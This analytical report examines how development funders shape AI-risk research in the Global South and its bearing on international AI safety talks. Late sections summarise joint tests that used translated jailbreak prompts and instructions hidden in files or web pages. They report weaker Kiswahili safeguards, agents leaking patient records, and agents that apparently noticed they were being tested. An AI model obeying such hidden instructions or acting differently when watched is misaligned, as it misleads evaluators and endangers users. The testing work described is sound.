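Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people for *Come to us first* between August and October 2023. The interviewees came from charities, international organisations and government agencies that had taken part in AI projects with a social purpose. Eight were based in India, Chile, Colombia or Kenya, and most of the others in the United States or Switzerland. The team wrote to 50 organisations, of which 14 replied, and found more interviewees through personal referrals. They asked each person, for about an hour, how the project had chosen its problem and its solution. After about 12 interviews, they were learning little that was new.

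Lin and colleagues concluded that funders largely determined which problems the projects addressed, which solutions they tried and how long they lasted. One interviewee's organisation suggested several ideas when it applied to a technology company for a grant. The company chose one, but the organisation would have prioritised another. The grant paid for a student team to help for three months. The team published a paper on its model, but the organisation never used the model. Another interviewee, who had worked on a platform for humanitarian data, described a "perverse incentive of responding to the donor" and warned that a platform built this way may fail because nobody else wants it.

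The technology company's grant is a rare case in which we know what the recipient would have done otherwise. The funder overrode the organisation's own order of priorities, which is steering in the strict sense. However, this interviewee and the one who worked on the data platform were both based in the United States and worked for international organisations. An interviewee in India complained instead that a year's funding was not enough for the team to build a working computer vision model to track bees in cities.

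Some organisations had more control over their projects than others. Seven of the 16 interviewees had started their projects themselves, four had been assigned to them by their employers, and five had agreed to work with technical teams that approached them. One of the seven wanted software to track misinformation and hate speech, and hired a company to build it because using a contractor would give the organisation the most freedom. Some of the five who were approached accepted partly because a prestigious partner would help with later grant applications. An organisation may therefore choose its projects with funders in mind well before it reads any particular call for proposals.

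Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two of the 14 projects reached the people they were meant for. Many interviewees still valued the projects because they had lowered their goals along the way. Researchers who adapt to a grant may likewise say sincerely that they got what they wanted, so interviews held afterwards probably understate how much the funder steered their work.

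The study could also overstate funders' influence. Lin and colleagues used a framework called Data Feminism, which begins by examining who holds power over data, so they were looking for imbalances of power. A team with a different starting point might have given more weight to the seven people who started their own projects. The sample was also skewed towards projects with publicity in English. Lin and colleagues suspect that these projects had more money or better results than most, in which case less visible projects may have gone worse.

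All 14 projects applied AI to a social problem, and none studied the risks of AI. Interviewees complained mainly that funders had pushed them towards AI tools that did not suit their needs. African evaluation specialists have raised a similar objection. MERL Tech Initiative's *Made in Africa* (2025), a report on using AI to monitor and evaluate programmes, argues for local priorities over "externally imposed technological agendas" and asks whether African evaluators should adopt these tools at all. In their later study of funding documents, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which funding led charities to adopt data tools, sometimes to the detriment of their original missions.

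A development funder could answer these complaints by letting communities choose the problem first and paying for AI only where it helps, but this would not obviously lead to more research on loss of control. So people outside the major hubs say that funders steer them, mostly towards using AI rather than from one kind of risk to another.

### What AI4D has asked its own grantees

According to FCDO, IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics in early 2024 to evaluate AI4D's first phase and help design the second. IDRC does not appear to have published the evaluation, but FCDO reports its main lessons, which were that AI4D should do more to connect its grantees with each other and with governments and companies, share knowledge better, and put its principles on inclusion into practice. On the evaluators' advice, IDRC also changed its innovation networks so that they would do as much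 research as innovation. FCDO does not mention any finding about whether grantees would have preferred other topics.

IDRC probably did not ask for an assessment of AI4D's agenda itself, judging by a tender it had issued a year earlier. *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023) invited bids to evaluate the same phase, though it is unclear whether this led to the Genesis contract. IDRC suggested questions about how well AI4D could strengthen "responsible and inclusive AI", influence policy, promote women's leadership and represent Africa's languages. The question that came closest to addressing the agenda was how well it was responding to emerging issues and to grantees' input. The evaluators could revise these questions but had to consult AI4D's staff and executive committee.

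Even if the evaluators had asked, grantees might not have answered frankly. IDRC stated in the tender that the evaluation would help it and Sida decide whether to refinance the programme. A grantee who told the evaluators that responsible AI was the wrong priority would have been weakening the case for renewing her own funding. IDRC told bidders in its *Questions and Answers* (2023) that there were 16 grants, each led by two or three people. That makes 32 to 48 project leaders, few enough that IDRC's staff could often have guessed who had made an anonymous remark.

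The evaluator, Genesis, had another tie to the funder because it also worked on AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa*, which sets out research priorities for the programme. There is no sign that Genesis softened its evaluation, and a consultancy that knows a programme well may notice problems that an outsider would miss. But a firm that hopes for more work from a client may be reluctant to say that the client's whole agenda is too narrow.

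Some grantees have also evaluated themselves. The African Technology Policy Studies Network (ATPS) ran AI4D's innovation network on farming and food, and reported to IDRC on the network's first two years in *AfriAI 2023 Conference and AI4AFS Hub Grantees Evaluation Report* (2023). ATPS wrote that the project had made "significant strides", that it had selected grantees transparently, and that they had performed well but needed some more training. All of this may be true, but a grantee is unlikely to mention in such a report that it dropped a better idea to fit the theme.

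The most relevant evidence from within AI4D comes from HealthAI, which studied the needs of researchers and innovators in the programme's global health network. HealthAI found that AI tools designed from the top down often fail to address local priorities. According to FCDO, one of the resulting papers also discusses people's intrinsic motivation to practise responsible AI, which supports the explanation that researchers care about it for its own sake. But HealthAI asked about regulation, ethics and gender equity, and the people it asked had joined a health network, so loss of control was unlikely to come up.

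### When a funder persuades

AI4D openly tries to change how its grantees do research. In the first phase, three groups that specialise in gender worked with a few of its hubs and laboratories, which they chose in consultation with IDRC. According to AI4D's *What does it take to achieve integration of gender equality and inclusion*, each team began with a guided self-assessment and then worked on a "change project". All the projects shared the guiding question of what it takes to build gender equality and inclusion into AI research for development, and nobody invited the teams to consider whether these should be the priority.

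In the year to March 2025, FCDO counted 85 researchers and innovators who had received training and support on gender, equality, disability and inclusion, which matched its target. If the training worked, some of them now collect data or ask questions they would not have otherwise.

This would count as steering, but the researchers might not see it that way. Someone who learned during such a programme that her crop-disease app was useless to women farmers might be grateful, and would say that she now studies gender because it matters. Neither "the funder made me" nor "I always wanted to" would be the right answer for her. A survey that offered only those two answers would misclassify everyone a funder had persuaded, and there may be many of them after several years of workshops. It would also misclassify a student who came to worry about loss of control over AI during a fellowship paid for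 by a frontier-safety funder.

### How to ask without exposing anyone

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to ask questions that people may be afraid to answer. In a survey of 400 AI researchers, for example, half of them, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year". The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I have changed my research topic to fit a funder's call." Everyone would report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the average were 1.9 in the first half and 2.2 in the second, the difference would mean that about 30% of the researchers had changed topic for a funder, and neither the funder nor the interviewer could tell who they were.

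However, the estimate is imprecise. If the answers in each half have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. With only the 48 leaders of AI4D's first phase, the margin would grow to about 57 points, too wide to be useful. The survey would therefore have to include many researchers whom AI4D does not fund, which would also allow a comparison with those it does.

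A list experiment also can't show what people would rather study. A survey could test this by adapting the hypothetical grants that Myers and Tham offered to American academics. Each researcher would see several grants for the same sum, with the funder's description of the problem and the amount of computing power varied at random. Their choices would help to show whether computing power or framing mattered more to them. The study would be cheap, and respondents would have no real donor to offend, though they may still give the answers they think a future donor would like.

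### Which risks experts rank highest

Surveys of experts on AI risk include very few people from these regions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's responses. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, but only three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Another 17 were in Asia, but they could have been in Japan or China rather than countries such as Bangladesh.

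Africa and Latin America together supplied 2.4% of these experts. The sample included two Africans, so the share of African experts who put a given risk first can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study can't show whether researchers in Africa rank loss of control lower than those in California do. Any claim it supports about what "international experts" consider most urgent is mainly about North Americans and Europeans.

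The entry requirements may be part of the reason. All the experts had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works on it, and most had done both. Two years of work on AI risk usually needs funding. Where no funder has provided it, few people will qualify, and the rest will be left out when the next funder consults the experts about its priorities. But more than two Africans certainly have that much experience of studying surveillance, bias or online abuse. The organisers may not have reached them, or they may not have thought of their work as "AI risk".

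There appears to be no survey asking AI researchers in the Global South which risks they consider most serious, who pays them, and what they would study with unrestricted money, though one may exist in a language other than English or in a donor's files. Official statements are a poor substitute because governments have their own reasons for emphasising some risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African governments' safety concerns were mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Morocco, which is not on FCDO's list of countries with an AI4D laboratory, had put the most emphasis on the risks of advanced AI.

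### Attitudes among foundations

Foundations also differ from one another in their approach to AI. Higdon and Raftree (2025), in *Archetypes of AI Adoption*, sorted philanthropic funders into four types: the Curious, the Doers, the Dreamers and the Skeptics. They found that foundations differed by mission and values, but found no major differences between parts of the world. Feminist and social justice funders in the Global South were more sceptical than others.

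If a foundation's mission matters more than its location, moving its grantmaking from London to Nairobi might not change which risks it funds research on. A development foundation with a Kenyan board might well fund the same topics as before, although it would probably know more about which projects were worth funding. Frontier-risk research would be more likely to get money from a new funder with a different mission, wherever that funder was based.

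The feminist funders' scepticism also suggests that critical views of AI do not come only from Northern donors. Some funders in the South evidently hold such views more strongly than their peers elsewhere. They may have reached these views independently, though some might rely on money from larger foundations abroad.

The implications of this scepticism for frontier-risk research are less clear. Someone who thinks that AI doesn't work very well has little reason to fear losing control of it, while someone who distrusts the companies that build it might worry about both surveillance and loss of control, and be glad to fund work on either. Higdon and Raftree were also interested in how foundations use AI themselves, which many were only starting to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy* (Coffman) cites a 2025 survey of 215 foundation leaders in which 81% of foundations used AI to some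 degree but only 4% did so systematically. A foundation might therefore count as sceptical because it won't let its staff put applicants' confidential data into a chatbot, which is very little evidence of what research it would support.

### What South Africans think

If the public worries about the same harms as development funders, researchers may have chosen their topics in response to the people around them. The best evidence comes from the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the Human Sciences Research Council has run every year since 2003 with a nationally representative sample. The 2024/25 round included questions on AI, and *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 3,095 interviews with people aged 16 and over.

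About two-thirds of South Africans had very little understanding of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. About a third had never heard of it, according to the University of Cape Town's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). Respondents worried about data privacy and about children seeing harmful content on social media. They wanted guardrails and human oversight, and hoped that over the next ten years AI would improve health and create jobs.

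These concerns are close to those of development funders, and none is specifically about loss of control. But people who have barely heard of AI can't have considered loss of control and decided that it matters less than privacy. A wish for human oversight could also apply to loss of control as well as to the funders' concerns. Someone who wants a person to check an automated decision on her welfare grant would presumably also want people to be able to switch off a system that no longer followed their instructions.

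AI4D paid for these questions too. The Global Center designed them for its African Observatory, with particular attention to how AI affects women and men differently. It concluded that South Africans need more education about AI, which it provides. The awareness figures are probably still sound, because the Council has long experience of the survey and the Global Center had no obvious reason to want them low. The choice of questions is more of a concern, because a funder that pays for a survey of public priorities can influence which priorities people can express.

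Earlier rounds of the survey avoid this problem. Ben Roberts, a researcher at the Council, presented results from 2,736 people interviewed between November 2018 and February 2019, before AI4D Africa began. He found that South Africans still knew rather little about the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular term for automation, AI and related technologies. *Promise or precarity?* (2021), which uses data from the same series, found fairly high aversion to robots and automation. AI4D can hardly have caused this aversion, since it had only just started and funds researchers, not the public. So there was probably local demand for research on AI and jobs before there was much aid money for it.

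Another South African survey, reported by TimesLIVE (2025), gives figures for several harms:

| View of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concerned that people will become less intelligent | 65% |
| Worried that it will eliminate jobs | 63% |
| Agree that people can use it to spread misinformation | 61% |
| Concerned about the use of their personal data | 58% |
| Agree that it is more likely to be biased than humans | 37% |

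The public's worries only partly match development funders' priorities. Jobs, misinformation and privacy all feature in IDRC's documents, but the most common worry, that people will become less intelligent, is not one of the main dangers IDRC lists. Bias, which is central to IDRC's view of AI, came last. The survey's wording may partly explain that low ranking, because people can believe AI is biased without believing it is more biased than humans. Still, if researchers were simply following public opinion, more of them would probably study how chatbots affect schoolchildren's thinking.

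The results of polls like this also depend heavily on whom the pollster reaches. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports on a survey, publicised by Google, in which 55% of South African respondents had used generative AI in the past year. The pollster questioned only people who were online, which explains how the figure could be so high in a country where a third of people have never heard of AI. A frontier-safety funder that commissioned a cheap online poll to measure concern about loss of control would mostly hear from people who already knew the technology.

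None of these published results concerns loss of control, and polls that cover both it and everyday harms are hard to find for Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia. A useful poll would need to describe loss of control in plain words, such as "an AI system that its makers cannot switch off", and make people weigh it against everyday harms. If 63% worry about jobs and 50% worry about uncontrollable AI, at least 13% must worry about both, and a government with one research grant to give still could not tell which subject people would rather it fund. Asking each person to divide ten coins between the two subjects would show their priorities much better.

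Even that poll would measure demand for research, not how serious the risks are. Most people in Pretoria or Manila can say whether they fear for their jobs, but they have no special knowledge of how likely a frontier model is to resist correction. Strong public concern about jobs is therefore a good reason to fund research on jobs, but it does not show that research on loss of control is unnecessary.

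## Consequences for international cooperation on AI safety

Governments that negotiate over AI safety depend largely on the specialists their countries already have. If funders have influenced which risks those specialists study, this could affect international talks, where officials from Nairobi or Dhaka must judge evidence about models built by companies in California or Hangzhou. Current funding might leave these officials badly prepared for agreements on severe risks, but it might also give their countries the institutions and public trust that such agreements need.

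### Where countries outside the hubs take part

The most technical of the international bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are government institutes and offices that test AI models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them.

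The American government's testing centre founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members dropped "safety" from the name after a later meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance, for independent organisations that test AI.

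The International AI Safety Report reviews the science of advanced AI for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first full edition, which Britain's science department published in 2025. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that nominated advisers.

The AI summits have involved many more governments, but their emphasis has changed. The table draws on Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*.

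| Summit | Governments behind the main text | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 29 | Safety |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, on a network of safety institutes | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | 61, without Britain or the United States | Innovation, economic opportunity and access |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88, including Britain and the United States | Access, adoption and development |

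The number of parties backing the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date of the count. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, for a total of 89.

In May 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, described two newer United Nations bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

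The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups. Its first session was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, proposed four themes: AI's opportunities and effects; unequal access; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. The agenda could therefore include both rights-and-inclusion research and frontier-risk research.

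### Who pays for participation

There seems to be no public account of who pays for delegates from poorer countries to attend these meetings. The South Centre wants organisers of future events to set money aside for them, which suggests that present support is too small. It also notes that the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue are in Geneva and New York, where visas are an obstacle, and proposes holding later ones in the Global South. The $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General has called for would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries rather than for negotiators.

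Members contribute mainly staff time to the network's joint tests. Singapore's institute ran most of the multilingual tests and wrote the instructions for checking the results, while the other institutes translated the material and judged answers in their own languages. This arrangement makes it easier for Kenya to take part, but also means Singapore makes many of the decisions about method.

Development funders pay for some of the expertise that delegations can draw on. Britain's African programme and the African Hub in Cape Town both aim to increase African influence over the global AI debate. Aid money can therefore affect what a delegation argues even if a finance ministry pays for its travel. A frontier-safety funder could have similar influence by training a ministry's advisers.

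### How present funding could weaken cooperation

Suppose governments at the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027, discuss a rule against releasing models that evade human oversight. A company reports that its model behaved well in 98% of tests. A specialist would ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested, because it might behave differently elsewhere. A delegate whose advisers have all worked on data protection might not know to ask. She would have to trust the company, trust a larger country's institute, or abstain.

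A shortage of specialists could also lead officials to see loss of control as a problem for the countries that build frontier models. Officials would get evidence about surveillance, jobs and language coverage from their own advisers, but would hear about loss of control mainly from foreigners who wanted them to accept new rules. Abungu and colleagues raised the possibility that developing countries would oppose strict safety rules. Such countries could weaken an agreement by voting against it or hosting data centres for companies that wanted to avoid it.

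There is some evidence for the shortage. Only two experts in the Delphi survey of AI risks were known to be in Africa. In the network's most recent joint test, Kenya worked on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain, the EU and Australia ran the experiments on hacking. But Japan, South Korea and Canada, which don't depend on development funders, did not run the hacking experiments either. The division of labour probably depended more on which institutes had already built such tests than on their funders.

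The evidence about attitudes is weaker. Research ICT Africa wrote after the New Delhi summit that global discussions of AI safety often focus on frontier risks while ignoring immediate harms, such as targeted hate and discrimination. AI4D has funded this institute, so its view fits the argument. But the institute asked for attention to immediate harms and did not say that frontier risks were imaginary. It is also a research institute, not a delegation, and there seems to be no public record of a delegate from these countries calling loss of control someone else's concern.

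The vote on the UN panel counts against the prediction of less support. About 60 of the UN's 193 member states are outside the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, so more than 50 of the 117 votes in favour must have come from inside it. Those governments approved a body whose mandate includes AI's risks, and the panel's members then chose as co-chair a scientist known for his warnings about loss of control. But approving a scientific panel commits a government to very little, and a rule limiting which models its companies could use would be a much harder test of its support.

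### Rights work as a foundation for agreements

Defenders of present priorities can argue that governments need working institutions and some public trust before they can carry out any agreement on AI. A data protection authority that has learned to demand documents from a technology company could later demand safety tests from the same company. People who have seen a regulator correct an unfair welfare decision may be more willing to accept its advice about a danger they cannot see.

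Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) extend this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They describe how human rights violations could erode democracy, which could cause coordination to fail and leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. On this view, someone who cares only about extinction should still care about rights. They call this path about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI that pursues the wrong goals.

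Loi and colleagues offer little evidence for that comparison. They also concede that empirical research is needed on their broader claim that longtermists, who believe effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, underrate such indirect paths. Each step in the path could also fail. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, a rights violation would lead to the last step 12.5% of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and Loi and colleagues object to invented probabilities when longtermists use them. Their argument gives a reason to study the connection between rights and cooperation, but it can't show how strong the connection is.

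They also argue that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other but in practice do not, because longtermists multiply small risks by an almost infinite number of future people, so no present harm can compete. This is a fair criticism of some longtermist arguments, but a government can worry about frontier risk without relying on them. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1% of the people now alive amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The 1% chance is a guess that someone could dispute, but governments often prepare for disasters whose probability they can only guess, such as a new pandemic.

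Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) make a more developed case for trust in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argue that the main AI risks in the Global South today come much more from long-standing patterns of extraction and exclusion than from the system failures that Northern governments usually mean by AI safety. Their examples include workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review violent material for AI companies, often without proper psychological support. They also cite road-assessment tools that failed in Tanzania because their makers had trained them on smooth American and European roads.

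Anthony and colleagues expect trust in AI to suffer when rules leave out such experiences, and cite a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. The poll is consistent with their argument but doesn't test it. It measured trust in AI, not in international agreements, and people may distrust a technology because they have barely used it. Distrust could even make a government keener on strict rules for frontier companies. Anthony and colleagues' ranking of risks dates from April 2024, before companies had released capable AI agents, and it concerns the risks countries faced then, whereas an agreement on loss of control would mainly be about later risks.

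A Kenyan official asked to support limits on frontier models might reasonably want the companies that build them to accept standards for how they treat the Kenyans who review their data. Negotiators could offer such standards, and a deal that included them would probably attract more support than one that covered only the limits. This is an argument for negotiating the two subjects together, which requires delegations that understand both.

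### Deployed systems that nobody examines

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, criticize the frontier bodies for a different reason, that they ignore the AI systems governments already use. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Yet across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

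Their most striking case is a model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Officials present the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the developers trained the model to predict whether the state would separate a child from their family, because that was the outcome it could predict best. Although its headline measure of accuracy was 0.94 out of 1, at the alert threshold it detected only 73% of the children whom the state did separate.

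About three children in 1,000 are separated from their families, and the model flags the 5% of children with the highest scores. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated. The model would flag 195,000 children, including about 8,500 of those 11,700, and miss the other 3,200. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

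Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits are scarce because of a lack of funding, not capacity, since more people would learn to audit if somebody paid for it. About a dozen institutions provide most of the money for AI in international development, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year, and the two researchers know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to require evaluation and to guarantee publication in the contract, before anyone knows the results.

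The two researchers' own cases show that money is only part of the problem. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. The child-welfare audit remained secret even though funders had paid for it. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court, and the resulting technical examinations showed that police had used a face recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the official list of fugitives. An audit therefore needs someone who can force an institution to open its system and publish the findings, and a court can do that as well as a funder. The researchers also have a financial interest in their recommendation, because the commercial arm of their organisation, Eticas, sells audits.

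Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they say that the network's institutes monitor only the safety of frontier models, in areas such as biological and cyber risk and loss of control, and have no tools for present harms. The network has tested models for fraud, leaks of personal data and failures in Kiswahili. According to AISI, Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise, with observers from the network, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks.

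They also count eleven members where the network lists ten, and credit the network with the International AI Safety Report, although their reference list gives Britain's science department as the publisher. These mistakes don't undermine their main point. The network has published nothing resembling an audit of the child-welfare model, and its members have no power to demand one in another country.

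However, the same evidence also reflects poorly on development funders. They have called responsible AI their priority for years, yet many of the systems that nobody audits were built with development money. The German agency GIZ has done more than most by paying for 13 light assessments of projects in Africa and Asia. If frontier-safety funders left these regions, the systems would still go unexamined, and a development funder could start requiring audits without taking any money from frontier-risk research.

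### What a joint test has in common with both kinds of work

A third possibility is that researchers on both kinds of risk need many of the same methods, so money for one would partly prepare a country for the other. The network's joint tests are the best place to look for evidence on this, because Kenya took part alongside countries that build or test frontier models.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Institutes translated about 700 English prompts into up to nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and people who spoke each language checked its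 judgments.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The automated judge often missed this because it counted the warning as a sign of safety.

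These findings were useful beyond the study of everyday harms. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's guidance on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, cites the exercise as evidence that safety training can fail in other languages. Someone seeking help with a pathogen could exploit the same weakness as someone seeking a stranger's address. Kenyan staff who check answers in Kiswahili are therefore doing work that frontier-risk researchers need, however their funder describes it.

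The next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser as well as answer questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Other tasks hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, or gave the agent an innocent request that it could carry out carelessly. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, ignored a hidden instruction or handled a risky request safely.

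| Kiswahili results | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, all tasks | 51% | 20% |
| Passed, fraud | 49% | 16% |
| Passed, sensitive information | 52% | 24% |
| Replied in Kiswahili | 100% | 74% |

The two models together passed 35% of the Kiswahili tasks and about 40% of the English ones. With 156 tasks per model in each language, the margin of error on the gap between languages is nearly eight percentage points if we treat the tasks as independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. A Kenyan ministry choosing a model for a public service would learn more from this test by comparing the models than by comparing the languages.

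Kenya's institute also made its own proposals in its chapter: more annotators fluent in Swahili, better automated judges for the language, and models that meet regional expectations about privacy. It had found that even the safer model would compile and share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. The automated judges' verdicts differed from those of Kenyan annotators on about 40% of the tasks, so a foreign laboratory relying only on those judges would have badly misread the results.

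A few agents appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. This test was about ordinary fraud, but the delegate in Geneva would need to understand the same problem. Someone who has seen an agent do this already knows one of the main reasons to doubt a company's reassuring results about loss of control.

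Seah and colleagues used only simulated tools, partly to avoid unexpected real-world effects. A setup mistake could remove that protection. If testers told an agent it was in a simulation but accidentally left it connected to the internet, the agent might break into a real company's system.

That company could be a bank in Accra. Ghana's government would then want to hear about the break-in quickly, even if it had no interest in building frontier models. A shared reporting system could record such break-ins alongside leaks of farmers' data from a chatbot, because investigators of both need to know which AI system was involved, what it did and whom it affected.

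The two kinds of work differ on secrecy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want evaluators to publish by default, since a hidden audit protects nobody. Canada's institute also argues for openness, but it would withhold test questions about biological or cyber weapons, because criminals could use them and developers could train models to pass. An African institute that had learned only to publish by default might release something dangerous, while one that had learned only to withhold sensitive material might accept a government's excuse for hiding an audit of its welfare system.

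A fraud test in Kiswahili does not measure whether a model resists correction, and an institute could run fraud tests for years without hiring anyone who could design a test that does. But the two kinds of test share methods, so the institute would already know how to run agents, check automated judges and spot a misleading pass rate. A funder of frontier safety research could add the missing expertise to Kenya's institute for far less than it would cost to build a new one.

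### What the New Delhi declaration kept and left out

The New Delhi summit should have been a good place to see whether development funders had taught governments to think about AI in terms of rights. India hosted it, most of the world's governments sent delegations, and the Global South had more influence over the agenda than at any earlier summit. According to DW, speakers repeatedly argued that countries should judge leadership in AI by the technology's practical effects, not by the power of their models.

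Most of the declaration concerns access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, and every initiative in it is voluntary. The endorsing governments called secure and trustworthy AI important and supported "industry-led voluntary measures", but the text does not contain the words "safety", "frontier", "risk" or "human rights", and it never mentions bias or gender. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports complaints that the summit failed to deliver binding safeguards for human rights. A frontier-safety funder could have made almost the same complaint about the lack of binding safeguards against loss of control.

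Negotiators probably settled the wording well before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. According to the Oman Observer, the Indian government released the declaration a day later than planned so that more countries could sign, but the substance did not change during the delay. Governments may have removed stronger language on rights or safety before 10 February, but no earlier draft appears to be public.

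Development funding does not explain the omission of human rights and frontier risk well. If funders had shaped the text, it would emphasize rights and inclusion, or at least mention human rights. Funding also cannot explain why Britain, France and Japan, which have their own institutes for testing advanced models, endorsed a declaration that omits frontier risk. The summits had also begun to move away from safety in Seoul and Paris, which were hosted by rich countries that did not need aid.

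National interest is a better explanation than funders' influence. India wanted investment and wide use of AI in its own languages, and Research ICT Africa puts the money pledged for infrastructure and local research at $250 billion. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the United States wanted to sell American chips, cloud services and models. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A text that both China and the United States would sign could hardly include strong commitments on human rights or frontier models, regardless of who had funded the delegates' advisers.

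In January 2026, during preparations for the UN's Global Dialogue, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, raised their lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and asked for AI that serves development, according to the South Centre. They have made the same demands about earlier technologies. Kenya's envoy, Ambassador Thigo, likewise said that the network of institutes, whose members mainly test models for dangers, should help make "the benefits of innovation" accessible to all nations, the Kenya News Agency reported. Kenya joined the network while AI4D was funding researchers there, so aid for responsible AI did not keep the country out.

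One frontier measure did accompany the New Delhi declaration. Leading AI companies voluntarily committed to sharing insights into how people use AI and to strengthening evaluation across languages and cultures. Kenya had been doing such evaluation in the joint tests, and Indian officials had asked for similar work when discussing the Global South Network. Countries outside the hubs thus had most success with a proposal that served their own citizens and helped expose weak safeguards in frontier models.

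The list of endorsers allows a rough test of whether development funding reduces support for international agreements. Of the 11 African countries with an AI4D laboratory, five (45%) endorsed the declaration: Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Tanzania. Only seven of the other 43 (16%) did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the critics were right, but the evidence is weak because the numbers are small and a country with a promising university and a willing ministry is more likely both to win a laboratory and to send a delegation to New Delhi. The declaration also requires little of its endorsers, so it can't show how the same governments would respond to a binding limit on frontier models.
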